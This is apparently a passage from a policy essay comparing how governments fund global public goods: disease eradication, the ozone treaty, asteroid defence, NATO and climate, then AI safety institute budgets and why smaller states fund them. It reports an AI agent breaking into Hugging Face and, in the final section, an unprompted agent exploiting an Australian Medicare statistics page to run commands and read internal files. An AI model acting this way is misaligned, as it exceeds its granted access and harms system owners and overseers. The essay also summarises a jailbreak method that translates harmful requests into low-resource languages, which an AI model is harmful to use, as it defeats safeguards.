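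The problems of polio eradication are harder to explain by a lack of national benefit. In 2004 Barrett estimated that eradication would save the United States $230 million a year if vaccination could stop, with a present value of about $7.6 billion at a 3% discount rate. The programme was then $130 million short of the funding it needed for the next two years. The campaign began in 1988 and was meant to take 12 years, but *Challenges to global measles eradication* found it still unfinished near the end of its third decade, after missed deadlines and cost overruns. Apart from funding, eradication is difficult because most people infected with polio have no symptoms, and the oral vaccine needs refrigeration and several doses.

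### The ozone layer

In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated what Americans would gain from limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited them, dates from 1987. Barrett gives the agency's results in his book *Environment and Statecraft*, in 1985 dollars:

| Who follows the Protocol's limits | Benefit to Americans | Cost to Americans | Benefit-cost ratio |
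|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | 65 |
| All the countries in the treaty | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | 170 |

The United States therefore had reason to act even if nobody else did. Acting alone would have cost it the same as acting with others, because it paid only to replace its own CFCs, though action by other countries multiplied the benefit by 2.6. Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer, many of them among Americans not yet born. But even if only a tenth of the benefit of acting alone had gone to people then alive, that tenth would have been worth more than six times the cost.

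The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that no country could make significant progress on the ozone problem by itself, especially in the long run. The table is compatible with his claim. American limits alone would have brought Americans 38% of the treaty's benefit, which was easily worth paying for, but would have left most of the problem to other countries.

American behaviour broadly matched the calculation. The government had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, long before the treaty. In 1986 the largest producer, DuPont, supported international limits, and it could expect to profit from selling substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a later fund helped poorer members pay for the change.

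Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the Montreal Protocol imposed substantial short-term costs to prevent dangers supported by theories rather than proven facts (Benedick 2005). This makes it the closest precedent for AI, though the evidence was stronger than his description suggests. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, though they had not yet proved its cause. As the evidence improved, governments extended the controls from 8 chemicals to more than 90. According to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), the ozone layer should recover by 2066, and the treaty prevents hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer and cataracts in the United States.

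### Asteroids

The United States pays for most of the world's defence against asteroids. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into a small, harmless asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. The mission cost roughly $325 million, nearly all of it American money. Europe has since launched a probe to study the result.

NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requests $304.2 million for planetary defence, including $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for dangerous asteroids. The telescope could launch as soon as autumn 2027, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). After that, NASA plans to cut total planetary defence funding to about $80 million a year.

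This spending is easy to justify on national grounds. If a life is valued at $10 million, a $304 million budget breaks even by lowering each American's risk of death by about 1 in 11 million. The benefit is roughly 8 to 13 times the cost, based on Judith Chevalier's figures for the cost per life saved.

Even so, Congress has not paid enough to meet its own target. In 2005 it told NASA to find 90% of nearby asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, and NASA had found fewer than half by then. The money also comes from NASA's science budget, which can be cut for reasons unrelated to asteroids. The White House proposed cutting that budget by 46% for the 2027 financial year (Dreier 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). Congress had rejected a similar cut the year before, according to Space.com's *Deja vu*. In May 2026 a congressional committee proposed $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor, to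 keep its launch on schedule (AGU 2026).

### NATO

Asteroid defence has one main payer, while an alliance has many. Olson and Zeckhauser predicted that the larger members would carry more than their share of the cost, and tested the prediction on NATO. University of Georgia's *International Alliances* reproduces their figures for 1964, including these:

| Country | National income | Defence spending, % of income |
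|---|---|---|
| United States | $569 billion | 9.0 |
| West Germany | $89 billion | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | $79 billion | 7.0 |
| Italy | $44 billion | 4.1 |
| Belgium | $13 billion | 3.7 |
| Turkey | $7 billion | 5.8 |

The United States had about 60% of the combined income of the 12 largest members and paid 71% of their defence spending. Across all 14 members with armed forces, the rank correlation between income and the share of it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation rises to 0.73 without Portugal, which was poor but spent heavily on defence because it was fighting wars in its African colonies.

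The figures support the prediction about large members but not the extreme version of the theory, in which the largest member pays for everything. The next 11 largest members still spent an average of 5.6% of their income on defence. Much of this spending bought national benefits, which critics of the theory note that large members get too. According to E-International Relations, higher spending brings large members influence over allies and business for their arms industries, and they can use their forces for their own purposes. Some of the extra American spending therefore served the United States' own interests.

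Later studies found that the pattern changed with the alliance's strategy. In 1980 Todd Sandler and John Forbes reported that each member's share of the costs had moved closer to its share of the benefits after NATO began relying more on conventional forces. In 2014 Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu found signs that large members were again paying more than their share. Since then, nearness to Russia has become at least as important as size. NATO's estimates for 2025 put defence spending at about 4.5% of GDP in Poland and 4% in Lithuania, against 3.2% in the United States. A small state that feels especially threatened can therefore be among the most willing to pay.

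### Soviet nuclear weapons

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Congress agreed to pay for securing and dismantling its weapons, under a law named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (Woolf, 2001) describes the programme's aim as reducing the threat these weapons posed to the United States. The annual cost rose from $400 million to over $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012).

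If each life is valued at $10 million, a nuclear bomb that killed 100,000 Americans would cause a loss of $1 trillion. A budget of $1 billion a year therefore pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of such an attack by 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure that reduction, but officials could count weapons. By May 2013 the programme had recorded 7,616 deactivated warheads out of a starting total of 13,300, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Arms treaties would have removed some of these warheads without the programme's funding.

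The United States began paying to secure former Soviet weapons a decade before its G7 partners pledged to contribute. In 2002 they promised up to $10 billion over ten years to match a US pledge. But the work required Russian consent. Russia let the original agreement expire in 2013 and ended most of the remaining cooperation the following year.

### Climate change

Sunstein points out that climate change, like ozone depletion, involves long-lasting gases from many countries and damage that is hard to reverse. But replacing fossil fuels costs far more than replacing CFCs, and by most estimates no country would avoid enough damage by acting alone to justify the cost. Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Will Cost U.S. More in Economic Damage* also reports that some of the biggest emitters face the least economic harm. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty,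 and worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2025.

*Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?* (Bilal and Känzig, 2025) challenges this explanation for the largest economies, using damage estimates based on changes in global rather than local temperature. By its estimate, each tonne of carbon dioxide does $226 of damage within the United States and $216 within the European Union. At those values, both would gain by eliminating more than 80% of their emissions even if nobody else did. Older damage estimates justified cutting only about a tenth as much.

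Most states would still have little reason to act alone. If harm is proportional to GDP, a tonne of emissions that costs the United States $226 costs Britain about $29 and Singapore $4. Of the three, only the United States would gain more than it spent on a measure costing $80 per tonne. The new estimate has not changed American policy either. The Trump administration has repealed $550 billion of funding for clean energy, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Penn Experts Weigh in on the Economic Argument for U.S. Decarbonization*. Either the government does not believe the higher figure, or it gives more weight to costs that voters would notice now.

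### When one state pays

The next table rates each case on four conditions that might lead one state to pay. The ratings are judgements and rely partly on hindsight.

| Case | National gain far above cost | Affordable remedy that works | One state's effort enough | Separate benefit to the payer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the donors' share | Some diplomatic credit | Eradicated |
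| Polio | Yes, if vaccination can stop | Mostly | Yes, for the donors' share | Little | Unfinished |
| Malaria | Unclear | No | No | Some | Campaign abandoned |
| Ozone | Yes | Yes, once substitutes existed | Partly | Sales of substitutes | Recovering |
| Asteroids | Yes | Tested once | Yes | Science | Search behind schedule |
| Soviet weapons | Probably | Yes | Yes, with Russian consent | Fewer weapons aimed at the payer | Many secured or dismantled |
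| Climate | Disputed | Costly | No | Cleaner air, new industries | Emissions at a record |

NATO is missing because each member bought its own forces, so nobody had to pay for the whole alliance.

A large national gain seems to matter most, but it did not guarantee enough money. The smallpox plan nearly lost its vote, polio eradication ran short of funds, and NASA missed its deadline. By the estimates above, the United States would have gained many times the cost in each case. Governments may therefore underfund AI safety research even when the national-interest case is very strong.

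These cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Smallpox and the ozone treaty are famous because they worked, and programmes that no government funded have left little evidence. Hindsight makes the decisions look easier than they were. In 1966 officials knew of four failed eradication campaigns and no successful ones. But success would bring the United States benefits worth 50 times the donors' whole share of the cost, so a 1 in 50 chance of success was enough to justify paying that share alone. AI safety research can pass the national test in the same way, even if it will probably fail.

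### How AI compares

The possible national gain from AI safety is larger than in any of these cases. If the risk of catastrophe is 1%, removing it is worth $34 trillion to Americans at $10 million per life. But the gain is harder to see. Ending smallpox vaccination saved money that governments were already spending, whereas preventing an AI catastrophe would not reduce any existing expense. The ozone case suggests that governments can act on a forecast, but in that case American officials could measure the chemicals in the atmosphere and estimate the resulting cancers.

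An AI safety research programme of $1 billion a year would cost about as much as threat reduction did at its height. But in 1967 the smallpox campaign already had a vaccine that had eliminated the disease from many countries, and no method of controlling highly capable AI has a comparable record. Funding AI safety research is closer to paying scientists to look for a vaccine. A failed search would cost little compared with the malaria campaign but, like that campaign's failure, could make governments less willing to fund another attempt.

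Whether one state's effort is enough depends on the measure. A single country could pay for a safety method and give it away, much as the United States could have paid the donors' share of smallpox eradication. Developers would still have to use the method, just as countries with smallpox had to carry out the vaccinations. Limits on dangerous AI development are more like limits on emissions, which need other countries to take part. They may be harder to agree on, since a state that stopped using CFCs did not fear that a rival would gain military power by continuing to use them.

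The military and commercial by-products of AI safety research resemble the national benefits that helped sustain NATO members' spending. Threat reduction is a more encouraging example, because the same work made both the paying country and other countries safer. Paying to protect foreign AI models from theft could work similarly, though it would also depend on the other government's consent.

Governments may have much less time to deal with AI than they had with these dangers. Nineteen years passed between the Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox and the last natural case, and scientists first warned about CFCs 13 years before the Montreal Protocol. Governments also had time to correct their mistakes. They tightened the ozone treaty when new evidence arrived, and the smallpox campaign changed its methods in India after routine reports missed many cases. If dangerous AI systems arrive within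 a few years, a state that waits for others to share the cost may lose most of the time in which its money could have helped.

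## Government budgets: what states now spend

Governments now spend so little on AI risk that they appear to be underfunding it, as they did those past programmes. The clearest figures are for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks.

According to a column in Mint, Britain's AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million and received £240 million from the government in 2025. The larger sum presumably covers several years. The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September.

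Three smaller countries announced funding when they set up their institutes. Canada promised C$50 million over five years in its 2024 budget. In 2022 Singapore put S$50 million into a digital trust centre that later became its safety institute, and in late 2025 Australia committed A$29.9 million. The last three rows of the table are rougher than the others because they are annual averages of these totals, over five years for Canada and Singapore and four for Australia.

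| Country and body | Period | Amount a year | Per head | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, AI Security Institute | Before the 2026 Budget | £66m ($89m) | $1.28 | 0.0022% |
| United States, CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | $10m | $0.03 | 0.00003% |
| United States, all AI work at NIST | Fiscal 2026 | $56m | $0.16 | 0.0002% |
| Singapore, AI Safety Institute | From 2022 | S$10m ($8m) | $1.30 | 0.0014% |
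| Canada, AI Safety Institute | From 2024 | C$10m ($7m) | $0.17 | 0.0003% |
| Australia, AI Safety Institute | From 2026 | A$7.5m ($5m) | $0.18 | 0.0003% |

Spending on comparable work is unclear for the European Union, Japan, South Korea and China. The EU's AI Office also enforces the AI Act, so its full cost would overstate spending on safety. Japan and South Korea run their institutes inside larger agencies, and China's counterpart is a network of existing institutions.

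### Six times or nine times

Published comparisons of the British and American institutes' budgets differ because they count different American money. Britain's £66 million is about $89 million at the exchange rate Hürriyet Daily News uses (£120 million to $161 million), which is nine times the $10 million Congress gave CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at "almost six times" because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which brings CAISI's money for the year to $15 million.

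A ratio of nine better describes what the two governments have chosen to give, while six better describes what the institutes can spend this year. The two ratios will match again once the loan runs out. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal 2026), an official slide deck, lists CAISI at $11.0 million, which would make the ratio eight.

The British figure is about to rise. If the extra £120 million from the autumn package is spread over three years, the institute will have about £106 million a year, 14 times CAISI's appropriation. HM Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million covers, but it spread £23 million for an AI Economics Institute over three.

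### What Congress has done about CAISI

Federal Budget IQ quotes the instructions that accompanied the fiscal 2026 spending law. NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement overall, but only "up to" $10 million on CAISI, the centre that tests frontier models.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Later that month the House science committee unanimously approved a narrower bill by Obernolte, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to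 $100 million, then withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. According to Transformer, a rule also stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, currently $20 million.

Even if the bill becomes law, CAISI will receive the $20 million only if Congress also appropriates it. An authorisation gives a programme a legal basis and permits a level of spending, but the money comes from separate annual appropriations.

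The administration has asked for more than the House bill would allow. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the fiscal 2027 request for CAISI at $27 million, while Gates and Szakal put it at $28.0 million. The difference seems to come from a $0.9 million inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work, which is counted entirely as CAISI's in the higher figure. Not all of the new money would go to preventing catastrophes. About $11 million would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems, including for national security threats. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of frontier models, and for promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

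At a hearing in July, the same week OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Obernolte repeated that CAISI would need close to $100 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more resources. He said the government struggles to recruit people who can test advanced models because private companies pay far more.

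Congress had passed no regular spending bill for fiscal 2027 when the year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Such laws usually hold agencies near the previous year's level, which for CAISI is about $10 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI research at NIST among the work the committee supports, as a way to make the country more competitive.

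Democrats will control both chambers from January, and any bill that has not become law by then has to start again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting a separate bill on frontier AI and may go ahead without Obernolte. The change of control will not necessarily hurt CAISI's budget, since Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment.

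### The distance from 1% of GDP

Jones's calculations for the United States support spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk in most scenarios. One percent of GDP is about $310 billion for the United States and $40 billion for Britain.

| Spending | Amount a year | 1% of the country's GDP is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10m | 31,000 |
| All AI work at NIST | $56m | 5,500 |
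| CAISI at the level Obernolte wants | $100m | 3,100 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $89m | 450 |
| The whole British security package of autumn 2026, if spent in one year | £415m ($557m) | 70 |

These factors exaggerate the gap because they compare different things. In Jones's model, safety spending is everything the country gives up to lower the risk, whoever pays. An institute's budget leaves out defence research such as DARPA's AI Forge, science grants to universities, and the safety teams inside AI companies.

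However, closing the gap would take an enormous amount of uncounted work. The largest federal AI item in this year's budget debate is the Pentagon's request for $46 billion to build government-owned AI infrastructure, reported in MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That money would mainly make the armed forces' AI more powerful. Even if a tenth of it went to safety, that would add only $4.6 billion, or 1.5% of the $310 billion.

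Budget figures could also omit a much larger cost, lost output, which was the main cost of the COVID-19 response that Jones uses as a benchmark. A government can impose this kind of cost on AI companies while spending little itself. In 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. If a rule of this kind held back products worth 0.1% of GDP for a year, it would cost the country $31 billion, a tenth of the 1% of GDP, and none of that would appear in CAISI's budget.

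A less ambitious standard is Shulman and Thornley's proposal to spend up to $10 billion on AI over ten years, or roughly $1 billion a year. CAISI receives 1% of that annual amount, and all of NIST's AI work receives less than 6%.

### The largest beneficiary is not the largest payer

The American institute, CAISI, gets one-ninth as much money as its British counterpart. If the two countries paid in proportion to GDP, CAISI would get nearly eight times as much as the British institute, about $690 million a year. Canada and Australia each spend roughly ten times as large a share of GDP on their institutes as the United States does on CAISI, and Singapore over 40 times. Economic theory, by contrast, predicts that the country with the most to gain will pay more than its share, or even the whole bill.

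Part of this gap is due to miscounting. Britain concentrates its work in one institute, while the United States divides its work among several agencies. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56 million and 93 positions for the agency's AI programme in 2026. If all of that counts, Britain spends only 1.6 times as much. Another $33 million of defence or science money for the same problems, equivalent to 22 AI Forge projects at the first-round limit of $1.5 million each, would put the United States ahead. But some of NIST's programme concerns ordinary technical standards, and Britain also has defence and science programmes outside its institute. To match Britain as a share of GDP, the United States would need to spend about $630 million a year on top of NIST's entire AI programme. Correcting the count could therefore put the United States ahead in total spending, but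 miscounting probably doesn't explain why the American share of GDP is so small.

Politics has weakened CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April, four days after he started, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. But hostility to AI safety does not explain the centre's budget well. CAISI received the same $10 million in each of the two previous fiscal years, the first of which was budgeted under Joe Biden. The Trump administration wants to more than double that amount while cutting NIST's overall laboratory funding by 14%. Apart from inflation adjustments, AI is the only part of NIST for which it requested an increase.

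CAISI's lack of a political constituency better explains its small budget. No law specifically authorizes it, and no region or industry depends on its grants. In fiscal 2026 Congress put $663 million into NIST's budget for local and outside projects chosen by its members, 66 times CAISI's share. Those projects have grateful recipients in particular districts. Nobody can identify a voter whom CAISI saved, and the smallpox campaign had the same problem.

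American officials may also think companies are already doing the work. Most frontier developers are American, they test their own models, and six large technology companies promised the White House in September that they would accept outside audits. A government that expects companies to pay has less reason to do so itself. However, Britain benefits from the same company tests, so this alone can't explain why it spends more. Britain, unlike the United States, can't block an American model by order. It has to persuade companies to cooperate, and an institute with scarce expertise gives them a reason to.

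The United States may also be free-riding on Britain. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Americans benefit when the companies repair those weaknesses, and British taxpayers have paid for part of the testing. Olson and Zeckhauser expected the opposite, that small allies would free-ride on large ones. But Trump's request in September to keep new models from British testers temporarily suggests that his administration does not want to depend on Britain.

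The remaining explanation is that American officials do not believe in the danger, or do not believe that testing reduces it. The Department of Transportation values a life at $11.8 million, so raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $100 million would be worth the money if it saved eight American lives on average, which means lowering each American's risk of death by about 1 in 45 million. Someone who had made this calculation and still refused the money would have to think the catastrophe almost impossible or the testing almost useless.

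Few members of Congress have made either argument in public. The committee approved CAISI's bill unanimously, and its main sponsor cited a loss of control at OpenAI as a reason to hurry. Doubt about testing is easier to defend, because no company or agency is legally required to act on CAISI's findings, so more money would improve its reports without ensuring that anyone follows them. On this view, Congress should give CAISI authority along with the money.

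The evidence suggests that low spending reflects routine and weak political support rather than a considered judgement that the risk is small. This may also explain why the theory fails here. A government that has never weighed the cost of safety spending against the benefit to itself can spend far less than its interest requires, while a smaller one that takes the issue up early spends more.

### Reading a government's values from its budget

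Chevalier's arithmetic for asteroid spending can also be applied to CAISI. If its $10 million lowers each American's risk of death by 1 in a million, it saves 340 lives on average, and the government pays $29,000 for each. If it lowers the risk by only 1 in 400 million, the government pays the full $11.8 million per life. The budget alone therefore doesn't show how much officials value a life, because it also depends on how much they expect the programme to achieve.

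A government that knowingly spends $10 million on a programme presumably thinks the benefits, such as prestige or an advantage over China, are worth at least that much. The most it would spend is harder to establish, because that requires a proposal the government understood and rejected. The $100 million amendment comes close to being one, but Obernolte withdrew it before a vote, partly because nobody had worked out the right sum.

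An agency's spending can also differ from its appropriation. The law lets NIST spend up to $10 million on CAISI but does not require it to spend the full amount. NIST's main research account ended fiscal 2025 with $81 million uncommitted, about eight times CAISI's appropriation. Given the shortage of recruits that Kratsios described, part of a sudden increase to $100 million might go unspent for a year or two.

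Changes in a budget are more informative than its level because they show how a government responds to new evidence. The administration wrote its $27 million request before the July attack on Hugging Face, and Britain announced its extra £120 million afterwards. The budget that replaces the stopgap law will be the first full American budget since the attack. If Congress leaves CAISI at $10 million in that budget, it will be harder to attribute the figure to inattention.

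## Case studies: why states without frontier developers fund safety institutes

Australia, Canada, Singapore, Japan and South Korea all fund AI safety institutes, although none of them has a company that builds the most capable models. They receive only a small part of the global benefit of this work, and when their testers find a fault, they depend on a foreign company to fix it.

The Australian government gave its institute A$29.8 million over four years. If a life is worth A$6 million, roughly the official Australian value, the institute pays for itself if it saves five Australians on average, or lowers each resident's risk of death by about 1 in 5.6 million. But A$29.8 million doesn't buy much research. If each dollar lowers the risk by as much as Shulman and Thornley consider realistic for their package, Australians get back about 78 cents per dollar, or 16 cents on the pair's cautious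 assumption. The spending is therefore puzzling unless the institute's work is unusually effective or Australia gets some other benefit from it.

The next table lists seven things a government might be paying for, with the evidence that would help to tell them apart.

| Possible motive | What the institute would mainly do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to models and warnings | Test models before release and alert its own security agencies | The government keeps paying after access ends |
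| Expertise to regulate or buy AI | Advise ministries and regulators at home | Regulators make decisions without it |
| Trust that speeds adoption | Certify products or reassure the public | It has little contact with the public |
| Influence over standards | Develop test methods with other countries | It only uses tests that others have written |
| Favour with allies | Follow the allies' priorities | It carries on when they lose interest |
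| Talent and industry | Support researchers and companies at home | It pays for research abroad |
| Concern for global risk | Study loss of control and publish the results | It works only on everyday harms |

A state can have several of these motives at once. Ministers have little reason to admit to some of them, so an institute's work is better evidence of why the state funds it than the speeches at its launch.

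### What Australian ministers and officials wrote

In public, Australian ministers justified the institute mostly as a way to build trust in AI. Ayres and Charlton (2025), in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, presented AI as a way to raise productivity and living standards, and said the institute would give Australians the confidence to use it. The Australian Government gave a similar reason in its reply to a Senate inquiry.

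Officials put more weight on advising the government than on reassurance. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefs released under freedom-of-information law, gives the institute three objectives: to help the government understand advanced AI, to help agencies and regulators respond to it, and to shape its governance "in line with Australia's interests". Two of the institute's four teams work mainly with agencies and regulators. The institute does not advise the public, and a separate body, the National AI Centre, explains its findings to industry. The institute would probably explain them itself if its main purpose were reassurance.

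Ayres and Charlton had also promised that the institute would be able to ensure AI companies obey Australian law. In February 2026 the department told Charlton that the institute would have no statutory powers and would not enforce anything.

Diplomacy also played a part. Officials wrote that the announcement would reaffirm commitments Australia had made at the AI summits in Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, and ministers made it nine days before the world's institutes met in San Diego. The department blacked out parts of the briefs, and those parts may contain other motives. In the passages it released, officials argue that the institute would improve government at home and cooperation abroad, and they don't estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

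### Industry and languages

Canada and South Korea give more support to the industrial explanation. Canada's 2024 budget included C$50 million for its institute, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package that was mostly for computing power. Part of the institute's research programme runs through CIFAR, a research organisation that has long supported Canada's AI scientists. When South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, the first director described it as a partner that would help Korean companies compete abroad, not a regulator. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis, so it may end up serving both purposes.

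Japan's institute has worked on standards, and in 2024 it published guides to evaluating AI systems and to attacking them to find their flaws. Japan and the United States also published a comparison of their AI guidelines, which helps companies that follow one set meet the other. Late in 2024 Singapore's institute organised a test for cultural bias in four language models, with participants from nine Asian countries.

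The need for tests in local languages helps explain why a small state would fund a safety institute. If a chatbot's safeguards fail in Malay, most of the people at risk live in or near Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. A developer in California has less reason to check for such failures, and an American or British institute may not have the staff. Because Singapore can't count on anyone else to do this testing, it is much less tempted to free-ride.

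The rest of the world benefits too, because an attacker can use whichever language a model's safeguards cover least well. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and GPT-4 gave usable answers to 79% of them. This makes safeguards across languages a weakest-link good, so a state that tests a neglected language may do more for global safety than one would expect from its budget.

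### The international network

The institutes work together in a network that began in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute. China is not a member.

Members have carried out three rounds of joint tests:

- In the first, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, invented facts and several languages. They found that small differences in method changed the results.
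- In the second, members tested two models in ten languages, and Kenya covered Kiswahili. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English.
- In the third, in 2025, they tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or carried out cyberattacks.

These tests fit the explanation based on standards better than the one based on global catastrophe. If two institutes get different results from the same model, a developer can dismiss whichever it dislikes, so all the institutes benefit from common methods. None of the three rounds mainly concerned systems that escape human control. At the founding meeting, members and a private foundation also pledged more than $11 million, most of it from South Korea, for research on AI-generated content such as deepfakes. That research addresses fraud and abuse, which governments already face at home.

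Kenya is the poorest member and had no dedicated institute when it joined. Its economy produces about 0.1% of world income, so its citizens' gain from a lower risk of catastrophe can justify only a little spending. But taking part in joint tests costs far less than running a laboratory, and it gives Kenya some say over how others test models that Kenyans use, and contact with experts it would struggle to hire.

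In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to a renewed focus on the science of testing, with Britain as coordinator. MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* places it in a wider trend. The British institute had replaced "safety" with "security" in February 2025, and the American one dropped "safety" that June. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the American centre, CAISI, has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

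The new name probably made it easier for the United States to remain a member. NIST describes the American centre's aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. The work continued under the new name, and members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss evaluation methods (AI Security Institute, 2026).

Australia's timing counts against the idea that small states fund institutes mainly to please the United States. It announced its institute five months after the American government dropped "safety" from its centre's name, and kept the word in the name of its own. In September 2026 Australia and Singapore were among more than 20 countries that backed a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). The same week,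 Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". A wish to please other allies, such as Britain, Canada and Japan, could still explain some of the spending.

### Britain and early access

Britain is a mixed case. Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. Britain gets jobs and expertise from DeepMind and can regulate what it does on British soil. But Alphabet, based in California, makes the final decisions about DeepMind's models, and most of DeepMind's rivals are in the United States.

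Of the countries here, Britain has the strongest case that funding an institute secures early access to models. Its institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. But developers give this access voluntarily, and the White House's request in September 2026 that American testers go first showed how easily it can end. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that Anthropic did not give the British institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only certain American organisations could use it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second such refusal in a month.

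A month later, Britain announced another £120 million for its institute. A state that wanted only early access to frontier models might have cut the budget instead. But Britain's testers had regained access by then, so the increase is only weak evidence that Britain wants more than access.

Influence is another likely motive. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham went to the United Nations to argue that Britain's institute should have a leading role in AI safety, with Britain as an "honest broker" between other nations. An institute with a strong scientific reputation makes that offer more credible than diplomacy alone could.

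### The Alignment Project

Britain also runs the Alignment Project, the clearest example of countries jointly funding research on loss of control. In February 2026 it had over £27 million and awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The department planned a second round for the summer. Researchers can also receive computing power and advice from the institute's scientists.

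The department names 14 partners besides the institute itself:

| Kind of partner | Number | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Public or publicly supported bodies abroad | 2 | CIFAR in Canada, Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Other British public bodies | 2 | UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency |
| AI and cloud companies | 4 | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services |
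| Foundations and investment funds | 6 | Schmidt Sciences and five others |

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The department published no figures for the other partners, so the Canadian and Australian shares could be small.

The fund looks more like one state leading than like the cost-sharing that economic theory describes, since Britain designed it, runs it and would probably continue it without Canada or Australia. Britain could also justify paying the full £27 million itself. At the British value of £2 million per life, the spending breaks even if it saves 13 or 14 British lives on average, which means lowering each resident's risk of death by about 1 in 5 million.

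The partners' money may still have made the fund larger. Britain launched it in July 2025 with £15 million, and the total had almost doubled seven months later. OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial reason to contribute because they need alignment methods for their own products. Australia has less commercial reason, since it could have read the published results for free and a fund in London does little to build an Australian industry, although Australian researchers can compete for grants. Its contribution is therefore some of the best evidence that a small state cares about the global risk, though a wish for good relations with Britain could also explain it.

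### The breach of the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Nobody had told it to attack anything. It was researching medical spending for OpenAI's internal work and had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server through the public page. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

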